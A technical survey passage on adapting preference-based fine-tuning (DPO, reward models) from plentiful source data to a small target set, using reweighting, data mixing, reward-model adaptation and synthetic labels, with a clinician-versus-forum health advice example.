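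*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) analyses this approach for models with a single best set of parameters. It shows that the outer loop raises the weights of examples with high influence, where influence now includes the inverse Hessian. If data is unlimited and the source distribution covers the target distribution, the density ratio is an optimal set of weights.

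Solving the problem exactly would require retraining the model after every change to the weights. Practical versions update the model and the weights together, which can shrink nearly all the weights to zero. In the algorithm that Ivanova and Ablin study, each update multiplies a weight by an exponential function of the example's influence, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the model changes slowly, the same example has the largest influence at each update, so its weight keeps growing relative to the others. With influences of 0.225 and 0.200, a step size of 1 and equal starting weights, the first example would have about 150 times the weight of the second after 200 updates.

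They observed this when training a linear classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, about 90% of which had wrong labels. The outer loop used correctly labelled images. When the weights changed too slowly, accuracy stayed at around 10%, no better than guessing. At moderate speeds, the method identified the correctly labelled training images, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained on those images alone. When the weights changed too quickly, they concentrated on very few images, or even a single one in the extreme case, and accuracy fell. The slowest setting that worked needed about 1,000 times as much training as the fastest.

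For models with fixed parameters, Ivanova and Ablin prove that the weights can generally settle only where there are no more non-zero weights than parameters. A language model has far more parameters than the forum has pairs, so every pair could keep a non-zero weight without exceeding that limit. Small advantages could still compound, though.

Later methods for preference data avoid learning a separate weight for each pair. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) learns a reward model across several source domains. An inner loop trains a policy on example responses, with the loss on each response multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and an outer loop adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy ranks preference pairs correctly. For a new domain, the reward model stays fixed and weights that domain's example responses, so the method needs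 target responses but no target preference labels.

Jia tested the method with Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on four domains of Amazon reviews and 18 domains of Reddit questions, always holding out the domains used for testing. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 rated the method's answers above the human-preferred ones 66.9% of the time on average, compared with 56.6% for DPO on the source domains and 60.3% for PPO with target responses. The PPO comparison is more informative, because DPO had access to the target responses only through the initial fine-tuning.

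### Meta-reweighted DPO for noisy labels

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) replaces the thousands of separate weights with a small neural network. The network takes as inputs the difference and the sum of the implicit rewards of a pair's two responses, and its output is used to compute a weight between 0 and 1.

The main version, PACMR-DPO, needs no trusted sample. It translates prompts into Chinese and back into English, and leaves the two responses unchanged. If the model is at least 60% confident about which response is better for the original prompt, the outer loop rewards it for making the same choice with the reworded prompt. A second version, MWN-DPO, uses the same weighting network but trains it on a small trusted sample of 256 pairs for summaries or 512 for dialogues. Qu and colleagues took these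 pairs from the training data and reversed any label that three language models all judged wrong.

They trained Llama-2-7B after randomly flipping some of the labels. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO trained on the same flipped labels. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Task and share of labels flipped | Without a trusted sample | With a trusted sample |
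|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 20% | 61.63 | 52.75 |
| Reddit summaries, 30% | 61.13 | 61.88 |
| Reddit summaries, 40% | 61.13 | 62.63 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 65.13 | 58.88 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 74.00 | 73.38 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 40.63 | 39.00 |

PACMR-DPO's 40.63% win rate is still a good result because it lost only about 17% of those comparisons and the rest were ties. The trusted sample made little difference at the two higher noise levels, and results were worse with it at the lowest. Qu and colleagues suggest that a few hundred pairs may not represent the full range of preferences, even when their labels are correct. All the runs used the same random seed, so chance could also explain some of the differences.

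A simpler rule, which uses $\sigma(m_i)$ as the weight and has no outer loop, captured part of the benefit. It gives less weight to labels that are unlikely under the current model. On summaries, it gave 61.50% with 30% of labels flipped, about the same as PACMR-DPO, but only 49.38% with 40% flipped.

Treating surprising labels as noise is sensible when they are mistakes, but it could harm the advice service. A model trained on forum votes would assign a low probability to the cautious answer winning, so PACMR-DPO could treat labels that favour it as noise, even though those are the labels that agree with clinicians. Consistency between two wordings of a prompt does not show what clinicians prefer, so a developer facing a preference shift should use the version that takes a trusted sample, with the 400 target pairs as that sample.

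In theory, that version can make the same correction for the shift as density-ratio weights that depend on the label. But like IW-DPO-R, it uses only a pair's two implicit rewards, so it can't limit the correction to health questions.

### Cost, and what happens when no source pair helps

The reported timings imply that exact influence scores for 10,000 forum pairs and 400 target pairs would take about 12 or 13 hours with Llama-3.2-1B, for each checkpoint. Most of this time goes into computing a separate gradient for every forum pair. Qu and colleagues avoid that step by moving the parameters slightly in each direction along the outer gradient $d$ and measuring how each pair's loss changes:

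$$d^\top g_i \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon d) - \ell_i(\theta - \epsilon d)}{2\epsilon}.$$

This needs only two evaluations of each pair's loss. With $d = \bar g_T$, the result is the influence score, so the same trick should cut selection time to less than an hour if rounding errors stay small.

| Method | Main extra computation | Role of the few target pairs | If no source pair is useful |
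|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | A gradient for every source pair | One average gradient ranks all pairs | Percentile thresholds still keep a fixed share |
| LossDiff-IRM | Training an auxiliary model, then two evaluations per pair | The auxiliary model may memorise them | Percentile thresholds still keep some pairs |
| A separate weight per pair | Repeated or joint training | They determine thousands of weights | The weights must still sum to one |
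| Weighting network with a trusted sample | An outer gradient and two evaluations per pair at each weight update | They determine one function of two inputs | All the weights can shrink |
| Jia's reward model | Gradients through 50–200 policy updates | Their responses matter, but not their labels | Training can reduce to fine-tuning on target responses |

With a threshold of zero instead of percentile thresholds, influence selection could in principle reject every pair, but with noisy scores it would still accept about half of a useless dataset. The weighting network can lower the weight of every pair at once, but Qu and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the updates stay almost the same size, so the model keeps learning from useless pairs unless the developer stops training.

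Jia's method has a more natural fallback, because if the reward model gives every response the same score, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses from the target domain. A reward model that gives much higher scores to the responses people in that domain like least would do more damage, because the exponential weights would make training favour those responses.

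## How should source and target data be mixed?

Reweighting and selection use the 400 target pairs only to decide how much the model learns from each forum pair. The developer of the advice service could also train on those 400 pairs directly, together with the forum data. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two average losses,

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda\,\hat L_T(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\hat L_S(\theta),$$

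where $\lambda$ is the share of the weight on the target pairs. Adding the 400 pairs to the 10,000 and treating all of them alike (pooling) sets $\lambda$ to 400/10,400, or about 0.04.

### The best weight for a single preference rate

Suppose the developer wants to know just one number, which is how often clinicians prefer the longer of two answers. The rate in the target sample, $\hat p_T$, is unbiased but noisy. The forum rate, $\hat p_S$, is precise but differs from the true target rate by some bias $d$, plus a little noise. A model whose only parameter was the margin between a longer and a shorter answer would minimise the mixed DPO loss by predicting

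$$\hat p = \lambda\,\hat p_T + (1-\lambda)\,\hat p_S.$$

With $s^2$ for the variance of a single label and $n_T$ and $n_S$ for the two sample sizes, the expected squared error of this prediction is

$$\lambda^2 A + (1-\lambda)^2 B, \qquad A = \frac{s^2}{n_T}, \quad B = d^2 + \frac{s^2}{n_S}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, $\lambda^* = B/(A+B)$. The squared error is then $\lambda^* A$, which is what the developer would get from $n_T/\lambda^*$ target pairs and no source data. For a rate near one half, $s^2$ is 0.25, and the typical errors in percentage points are:

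| Bias of the forum rate | Best $\lambda$ | Error, target pairs only | Error, pooled | Error, best mix | Target pairs the best mix is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10,400 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 500 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 406 |

With a bias of 5 points, 10,000 forum pairs help only as much as about 100 extra target pairs, and pooling is worse than ignoring the forum data. When adding source data makes target performance worse than using target data alone, the effect is called negative transfer. Here pooling causes it whenever $d^2 > s^2/n_T + s^2/n_S$, which happens when the bias is above about 2.5 points.

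That threshold is also the standard error of the observed difference between the two rates, so a bias large enough to make pooling harmful can easily be too small for 400 pairs to detect. The developer therefore has to choose $\lambda$ without knowing $d$ well. Using $\lambda = 0.80$ when the bias is 1 point raises the error from 1.0 to 2.0 points, while using $\lambda = 0.17$ when the bias is 5 points raises it from 2.2 to 4.2. Giving the target data more weight is safer in this example, because the error at $\lambda = 1$ is 2.5 points whatever the bias.

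### From one rate to a language model

The formula shows what the best weight depends on, but it can't supply a value for DPO because a language model learns many preferences at once and the bias differs between them. Clinicians and voters may agree about clarity but differ by 50 points on a bold piece of health advice, so any single $\lambda$ will be too high for some preferences and too low for others.

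A model with billions of parameters can also fit all 400 target labels, including accidental ones. Its error from a small target sample could then be much larger than the estimate $s^2/n_T$, which is a reason to use more source data. If the network is flexible enough to fit both datasets, $\lambda$ may stop mattering late in training, as weights on individual pairs do.

Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, analyse the same trade-off for classifiers in general. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their bound has the form

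$$\text{target error} \;\lesssim\; \text{lowest achievable} + C\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{n_T} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_S}} + (1-\lambda)\,D.$$

$C$ grows with the complexity of the class of classifiers. $D$ is larger when the inputs from the two domains are easier to tell apart, and when no single classifier does well on both, which is how a preference shift raises it. Because the mismatch enters as $D$ and not $D^2$, the best weight on the target data reaches exactly 1 once $n_T$ exceeds $(C/D)^2$, and the source data get no weight.

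With the best $\lambda$, the bound is always at least as tight as it is for target data alone or for equal weights. But this compares bounds rather than actual errors, and such bounds can be very loose. Tian (2024) gives a related bound in *Lecture 2* for training on source data only. One of its terms is twice the total variation distance between the two domains' inputs. For the advice service that distance is at least 0.70, so the term is at least 1.4, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

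### When more source data cannot help

A result about the Bradley-Terry model is closer to DPO. Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Preferences*, consider people who compare the same items on several attributes, such as overall liking, taste and smell. The aim is to estimate each item's reward for one attribute with help from comparisons on the others. If $\delta$ is the largest difference between the target rewards and the rewards that best describe the pooled data, the guaranteed error is roughly

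$$\delta + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_T+n_S}} \quad\text{with transfer, and}\quad \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_T}} \quad\text{without it.}$$

This treats the constant $c$ as the same in both cases. More source comparisons shrink the second term of the transfer bound but leave $\delta$ unchanged. Transfer improves the guarantee only if $\delta$ is small compared with the error from the target data alone. The theory also assumes that a single Bradley-Terry model can describe the pooled data. Hermes and colleagues note that an average of several Bradley-Terry models usually isn't itself a Bradley-Terry model.

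Their simulations show the same data source changing from helpful to harmful. In one set, there were 20 items and five other attributes, some very similar to the target attribute and some not. These are the average errors in the estimated rewards:

| Comparisons per attribute | Target attribute only | All attributes pooled | Screened, pooled, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
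| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 1,500 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Pooling everything helped with 500 comparisons per attribute but hurt with 1,000 or more, because the mismatch kept its error from falling much with more data. The last column comes from a method that first screens the attributes. It splits the target data into three parts and drops an attribute if adding its data to two of them clearly raises the loss on the third. The developer could screen forum topics this way, but each part would contain only about 133 target pairs, and the rule allows small increases in loss, so a mildly harmful topic could pass. Each simulated item also appears in many comparisons, whereas a response in a preference dataset often appears in only one.

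Neither extreme, nor a plain half-and-half split, need be the best choice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples*, study agents that learn from fixed recordings, with a few from the target environment and many from a similar one such as a simulator. Under simplifying assumptions, the best weight on the target data is

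$$\lambda^* = \frac{\xi}{\xi + \kappa\varsigma},$$

where $\xi$ is the squared mismatch between the environments, $\varsigma$ is the variance from having few target recordings, and $\kappa$ reflects how often the same situations occur in each dataset. When $\kappa$ is 1, this is the formula for the single preference rate with unlimited source data.

Researchers tested seven weightings of source and target data on five video games with two learning algorithms, using 1,000 target samples and 40,000 source samples. Neither dataset alone was best in any of the ten combinations of game and algorithm, and equal weighting was best in two, both from the same game. Five of the seven weightings were mixtures, so a mixture being best in all ten is fairly good evidence for mixing, though it doesn't show how precisely the weight must be chosen. The best weight moved towards the target data as the target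 sample grew, and towards the source data when the two sets of game levels overlapped more.

Likewise, in the formula for the preference rate, the best $\lambda$ for a bias of 5 points rises from 0.80 with 400 target pairs to 0.98 with 4,000. A developer who keeps collecting clinicians' labels should therefore rely less on the forum data over time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, build this idea into online training. They start with several existing reward models of unknown quality, each of which defines a source policy. Their theory shows that, under RLHF's KL penalty, a policy that scores nearly as well as the optimal policy must also cover the responses the optimal policy favours. It is therefore reasonable to collect data with the highest-scoring source policy.

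Their practical algorithm estimates each source policy's win rate against the model in training. It uses responses from the best source policy while that policy still beats the model, then switches to the model's own responses. They tested it on news summaries, with an 80-million-parameter model, DPO as one of the training methods, and a reward model in place of human judges.

The switch limits negative transfer, because a poor source policy soon loses its influence. But the guarantee contains a factor of about $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is nearly 500 million, so the guarantee is informative only for policies already almost optimal. The method also needs new target labels throughout training, which a fixed set of 400 pairs can't provide.

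### Repeating the target pairs or saving them for last

The simplest way to raise $\lambda$ is to repeat the target pairs. Five copies of each give a weight of 0.17, 25 copies give 0.50, and 100 copies give 0.80. With 100 copies, the model would see every target pair 100 times in one pass through the forum data. If a fifth of the clinicians' labels are choices that most clinicians would reverse, the model could easily memorise those 80 labels.

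Multiplying the loss on each target pair by 100 has the same effect on the average gradient as repeating the pair 100 times, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Limiting the repetition does, but it leaves most of the forum data unused. With three passes over the target pairs and $\lambda = 0.80$, the model trains on 1,200 target examples and only 300 forum pairs, or 3% of the forum data.

Training in two stages avoids this conflict. The model can make a full pass over the forum pairs and then two or three short passes over the target pairs. Hermes and colleagues do something similar after pooling. They re-estimate the rewards $r$ from the target comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the pooled estimate $\hat r$:

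$$\min_r\; \hat L_T(r) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert r - \hat r\rVert^2.$$

The result depends only on the target data when $\mu = 0$ and stays at the pooled estimate when $\mu$ is very large. In a second stage of DPO, the learning rate and the number of steps have to be the main limits on how far the model moves from the pooled estimate, because $\beta$ doesn't limit how far the margins can grow.

The developer also has to choose a reference policy for the second stage. On the earlier health question, perfect training on the forum data gives the bold answer a margin of 0.85. If the developer keeps the original reference policy, a clinician's label for the cautious answer starts the second stage with a margin of −0.85, so its gradient is scaled by $1-\sigma(-0.85) = 0.70$, compared with 0.30 for a label favouring the bold answer. The update is therefore strongest where clinicians and voters disagree.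 If the model trained on forum data becomes the new reference policy, all margins restart at zero and the gradients for both labels are scaled by 0.50.

The two choices also lead to different optima. With the original reference policy, a second stage that ran to its optimum would reproduce the clinicians' preferences on this question. With the new one, DPO's formula for the optimal policy applies twice, which gives

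$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_V(x,y) + r_C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $r_V$ and $r_C$ are the rewards that describe the voters' and the clinicians' preferences. The voters' lead of 0.85 for the bold answer and the clinicians' lead of 1.39 for the cautious one partly cancel. The policy ends up as if 37% of judges preferred the bold answer, when only 20% of clinicians do. A few hundred pairs and a short second stage won't reach either optimum, but the calculation favours the original reference policy when the developer suspects a preference shift.

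### AutoMixAlign

Some methods adjust the mixture during training. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, propose one for DPO on several datasets that each teach a different task, such as coding or harmlessness. The aim is to do well on every task, which is different from fitting one target distribution. The method works as follows:

1. Train a separate specialist model on each dataset with DPO, and record its loss on every pair.
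2. Train a single generalist model on all the datasets. For each pair $z$ from task $i$, compute the clipped excess loss, $\max\{\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_i; z),\, 0\}$, where $\theta_i$ are the specialist's parameters.
3. Shift weight towards the tasks with the largest average excess, and update the generalist to reduce the weighted excess.

A pair stops contributing once the generalist's loss on it is as low as the specialist's. The reweighting version, AMA-R, draws equally from all tasks and multiplies their losses by the weights. The resampling version, AMA-S, uses the weights as sampling probabilities, with a minimum probability for every task. Both provably converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex, but a language model's loss is not convex.

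Corrado and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open model, on three combinations of datasets. These are the average benchmark scores, in per cent:

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| DPO on pooled data | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| DPO, equal sampling from each task | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
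| Average of the specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AMA-R | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AMA-S | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 9.42%" is AMA-R's 9.42-point lead over equal sampling with all three tasks. Its lead over pooled data in the same setting is 3.43 points. Neither equal sampling nor pooling was reliably better than the other. Equal sampling scored 3.8 points higher than pooling in the second combination but 6.0 points lower in the third, where its score on one coding benchmark fell from 49.90 before training to 27.70.

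In the ablations, clipping appears to have contributed more than the adaptive weights. With all three tasks, equal sampling scored 44.96 with the ordinary DPO loss and 52.05 with the clipped excess loss. Adding adaptive sampling raised the score to 53.18. Without clipping, AMA-S passed the coding specialist's loss within half an epoch, and it scored 48.56 instead of 55.76 on the same coding benchmark. Corrado and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

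Repeated data can reduce how often other data is sampled. In another test, the training set had 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of the same 250 coding pairs, with each copy counted as a separate task. AMA-R sampled every task equally, so it drew only about 1,136 safety examples per epoch, and at most 90% of its responses were non-toxic. AMA-S sampled the safety data more often and quickly reached almost 100%.

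This procedure takes about as much compute as two ordinary DPO runs, which is modest compared with trying many mixtures. But the objective is wrong for the advice service, because it treats the forum voters' preferences as equal in importance to the clinicians'. On the bold health question, a forum specialist would predict that the bold answer wins 70% of the time, and a target specialist would predict 20%. Equalising the two clipped excess losses would leave the generalist predicting about 45%.

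Clipping could still be useful on its own to stop training on target pairs that the model has already learned. But a specialist trained for several epochs on 400 pairs may have memorised them, in which case its losses would be close to zero and clipping would hardly ever take effect. One solution would be to train several specialists on different parts of the target sample and record each one's losses only on pairs it had not seen.

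### The quality of the preferred responses

The mixing weight treats all source pairs alike, but some have much better responses than others. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of preferred and rejected responses separately. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, these were the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, in per cent:

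| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response changed it by at most 2.9 points. In another comparison, better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap within pairs stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

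Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, and the two responses in a pair are independent, then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference policy, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model learns to imitate the preferred responses and can't do better than them. The argument for a ceiling is weaker at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, where the exponent is 10. If long answers make up 60% of the preferred responses and 40% of the rejected ones, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 3,300, far more than imitation would. The evidence that preferred responses are important therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

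One of these experiments compared ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses with a form of DPO that kept the same preferred responses and drew the rejected ones from the model during training. The win rates were close, at 35.8% and 37.6%.

For the advice service, "quality" has to mean what clinicians judge to be good. A forum answer that won its vote is a poor preferred response if a clinician would consider it unsafe, even if the losing answer was worse. Clinicians could rate a sample of the winning answers, each on its own rather than against the losing answer, which would show whether the forum data should get much weight on health questions.

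Pan and colleagues also tested mixing in on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the existing preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A 20% share was no better than 10% in either case. With good preferred responses, however, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

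The 400 target pairs from the service are close to on-policy, since they compare answers from the developer's own model. Including three copies of each would raise their share to about 11%. That would match the proportion in the experiment but not its variety, because the model would train on the same 400 comparisons repeatedly. The model could easily generate thousands of new answers to the service's prompts, but the developer would still need a way to label them.

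## Can a few target labels be extended with reward models or synthetic preferences?

One option is to adapt a reward model on the clinicians' 400 pairs, then use it to label thousands more pairs of new answers to the advice service's prompts. Another is pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger model, called the teacher, makes synthetic preference pairs for the same prompts.

Either way, the training data would consist of the service's own prompts and answers to them, so most of the prompt shift and response shift would disappear without importance weights. The preference shift is harder to remove. Suppose a reward model picks the answer that most clinicians prefer 75% of the time. If its errors are random, they halve the average gradient near the start of training, and 10,000 of its labels are about as useful as 2,500 clean ones. But if the errors all come from favouring confident answers, extra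 labels only teach the policy the same bias.

### Adapting a reward model on a few thousand pairs

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, reduce the need for task-specific labels by giving the reward model broad training first. Their reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs a letter for the better one. Its training has three stages:

1. Without any labels, the model learns to write both responses to each prompt.
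2. It learns from general-purpose preference labels to name the better response.
3. It trains on a small number of labels from the task at hand.

The first two stages used 400,000 pairs from a public collection. The second stage also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the preferred response at 90% instead of 100%. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, whereas without smoothing it keeps falling as the margin grows. The developer could smooth the clinicians' labels in the same way, so that the model does not become ever more confident about pairs it has memorised.

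Wang and colleagues adapted the model to summarisation with up to 10,000 labelled pairs. With 3,000, it ranked 75.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. They consider even 1,000 pairs enough for a high-quality reward model, but that was the smallest sample they tried, so any estimate for 400 pairs is an extrapolation.

The broad training probably did much of the work. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the unlabelled pairs in the first stage and then trained on 5,000 summarisation labels:

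| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summarisation |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, with summarisation removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs | 71.6% |
| 100,000 summarisation pairs | 74.7% |

Even the best of these models scored lower than the earlier one, which was trained with only 3,000 summarisation labels. The description of this experiment mentions no general preference labels, and these models were trained on a quarter as many unlabelled pairs as the earlier one. The general collection also included summarisation responses, so the earlier model had probably been trained on some summarisation data before the 3,000 labelled pairs.

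For the advice service, the first stage is easy because the developer can generate unlabelled pairs of answers at will. The second is riskier because, if its labels come from the forum, training on the 400 clinician-labelled pairs has to undo a preference for bold health advice before it can instil a preference for caution.

### Learning from unlabelled target answers

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled target responses for a different purpose. Their method, DIAL, tries to make the reward model's internal representations of source and target examples indistinguishable, so that whatever it learns from the source labels also applies to the target. The model has two outputs, a reward and a score from a critic, and training solves

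$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\left\{ L_{\mathrm{src}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda \max_{\psi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big]\Big)\right\}.$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{src}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on labelled source pairs, and $d$ is the critic's score for a prompt and response. The parameters $\theta$ belong to the language model, $\phi$ to the reward output and $\psi$ to the critic. The critic learns to score source examples higher than target examples, while the language model learns representations that make this impossible. A penalty stops the critic's score from changing too steeply. Under this limit, the largest possible difference in average scores is the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.

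Wu and Choudhury prove that the target error is at most the source error plus $\tfrac{1}{2}KW$, where $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change between similar examples. But the theorem assumes that both domains share one true reward function, so it doesn't cover a shift in preferences. If clinicians and voters judged identical pairs and disagreed on every one, $W$ would be zero, yet a reward model that was almost always right for voters would be almost always wrong for clinicians.

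The few-shot experiment avoids this problem because its labelled pairs come from the target distribution itself. Wu and Choudhury took a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers and kept the labels on only ten pairs. A reward model trained on those pairs was 84.5% accurate. DIAL, which also used 130,000 unlabelled examples, reached 92.0%. Both figures are averages over three different sets of ten pairs, and DIAL's gain ranged from 3 to 10 points across those sets.

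That dataset is unusually easy, since a model trained on all the labels was 99.9% accurate. The safe and unsafe answers evidently form two separate groups, and ten labels can be enough to show which is which. Two answers from the same model to the same health question are unlikely to differ so clearly. On a harder transfer, from short fragments of student essays to whole essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58, while training on target labels gave 0.86.

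Matching the domains can also destroy useful information. Health questions are far more common in the service than on the forum, so the representations can match only if many health questions become indistinguishable from other questions. That would make it harder for the reward model to learn that caution matters more for health. First resampling the forum data to 80% health would reduce this problem. Using the clinicians' 400 pairs as the labelled set, as in the few-shot experiment, would deal with both the topic mix and the preference shift.

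An earlier method used unlabelled responses to keep a reward model useful as the policy changes. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, observed that during RLHF the reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt become more and more alike. Their remedy takes two steps for each batch:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{src}}(\theta').$$

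The quantity $J$ measures how far apart the rewards are for the current policy's responses to the same prompt. The first step temporarily changes the parameters to spread these rewards out. The second step computes the gradient on labelled source pairs at the changed parameters and applies it to the original ones. Using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Dou and colleagues could repeat RLHF for three or four rounds, with improvements each time and no new labels.

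However, $J$ depends only on the size of each difference, so it is the same whether the bold or the cautious answer leads by 1. MetaRM can therefore widen the gaps between a reward model's scores without making the model more accurate. A developer with target labels could replace $J$ with the negative of the loss on the clinicians' pairs, so that the temporary step moves the reward model towards their rankings.

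### Reweighting an ensemble of reward heads

A few labels may be enough to choose among existing reward functions. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) trains one network with many output heads, each a separate reward function fitted to the same preference pairs. The heads contain different fixed random components, so they can disagree on pairs that the training data leave ambiguous. Adding 100 heads to a two-billion-parameter model increased its size by 0.03%.

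The target labels then determine the weight of each head,

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-E_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}},$$

where $E_k$ is the head's total loss on the target pairs. If this is the number of pairs it ranks wrongly, then after five labels a head with one error has about 20 times the weight of a head with four. No retraining is necessary, and Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 personalisation tasks.

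In one comparison, on harmlessness preferences, the heads were 50.9% accurate with equal weights, barely better than guessing. Reweighting raised accuracy to 57.7%, about 30% of the way to the 73.3% achieved by fine-tuning on harmlessness data.

Reweighting the heads can't reverse a ranking they all share. If every head gives the bold answer a higher reward than the cautious one, so does every weighted average of them. Heads trained only on forum votes might well differ in whether they reward long answers for their length or their detail, but they would probably all score bold health advice above cautious advice. For reweighting to help here, the developer would need to include some training data from people who favour caution.

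The formula also weights the heads too unevenly for a sample of 400 labels. A head with 64% accuracy makes 144 errors and one with 62% makes 152, so the first gets about 3,000 ($e^8$) times the weight of the second. A two-point difference can't be detected reliably with 400 labels, so the developer should shrink the losses before computing the weights, or fine-tune instead. In a synthetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, reweighting was better with very few labels, but fine-tuning became better as the number grew.

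Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, create more training pairs from each human label. A language model judges every labelled pair several times, explaining its reasoning each time. Each judgement that agrees with the human label is then paired, as the preferred response, with each judgement that disagrees. If two judgements agree and three disagree, this gives six training pairs. Zhao and colleagues report that a reward model trained this way on 3,000 labelled pairs performs about as well as models trained on large datasets.

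They selected those 3,000 pairs for quality from a set of 80,000, which a developer with only 400 labelled pairs cannot do. 400 pairs could become 2,400 in this way, but the larger dataset would still contain only 400 choices by clinicians.

### Synthetic pairs from a stronger teacher

Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO trained only on source data loses performance in the target domain. In their summarisation experiments, pseudo-labelling gave the highest target scores. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write three responses to each target prompt. They then paired each response with the one already in the dataset and always labelled the Llama response as preferred, without comparing the two.

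The gain could come from the teacher's better writing or from training on the right domain. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues also had the same teacher write responses for the source domain. These are win rates on news summaries for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.07 | 58.09 |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 44.15 | 62.88 |
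| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 83.37 | 78.50 |

For DPO, the teacher's writing added 4.8 points, and switching from Reddit posts to news articles added another 15.6, so domain relevance accounts for about three quarters of the gain. Some of the gain is possible without a teacher. Fine-tuning on human summaries from both domains, followed by DPO on Reddit preferences, reached 68.50.

DPO lowered the win rate by almost five points after fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries, which suggests that the benefit came from imitating the teacher and not from the comparisons. The drop was larger in one of the safety experiments, where OLMo-3-7B scored 95.64 on requests about violence after fine-tuning on the teacher's responses but 63.14 after DPO on the synthetic pairs. KTO and ORPO kept the score above 95. A developer who uses pseudo-labelling should therefore test fine-tuning on the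 teacher's answers before adding DPO.

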